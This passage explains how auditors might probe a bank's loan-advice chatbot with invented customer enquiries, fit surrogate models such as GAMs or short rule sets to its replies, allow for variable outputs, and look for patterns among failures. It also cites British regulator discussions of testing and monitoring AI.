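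Suppose the bank uses a chatbot to answer questions about loans. An auditor could write 10,000 enquiries from invented customers who differ in age, income and employment, record whether each reply encourages the customer to apply, and fit a GAM or a set of rules to the results. This might show that the chatbot discourages self-employed customers, but not that it also discourages people who make spelling mistakes, unless the auditor had thought to record spelling.

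Chatbots also vary their replies to the same enquiry. If an enquiry gets an encouraging reply 80% of the time, a surrogate that gives a fixed answer can be expected to match at most 80% of the replies. The auditor should therefore send each enquiry several times and fit the surrogate to the share of encouraging replies. Otherwise, a low fidelity figure could reflect either a poor surrogate or an inconsistent chatbot.

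The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that, in discussions with British financial firms, several participants no longer thought it tenable to validate complex AI by understanding how inputs lead to outputs. Some wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring the results. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe similar work by a group that advises British regulators. Its members define explainability for generative AI by whether people can understand its decisions and tell if it is behaving as intended. Their methods include human oversight, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and records of decisions. They also note that suppliers can update one component of a system without changing the rest, which could make earlier summaries of its behaviour out of date.

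Such tests measure how often a system fails, but a global explanation should also describe which inputs it fails on. If a chatbot gives bad advice in 20 of 1,000 test enquiries, the 2% failure rate doesn't show whether those 20 have anything in common. An auditor could fit a few short rules to the test results, as BETA does with a classifier's labels, and might find that most of the failures involve self-employed customers. Because a pattern in only 20 failures could be due to chance, the auditor would then need to write new enquiries from self-employed customers and test the chatbot on them.
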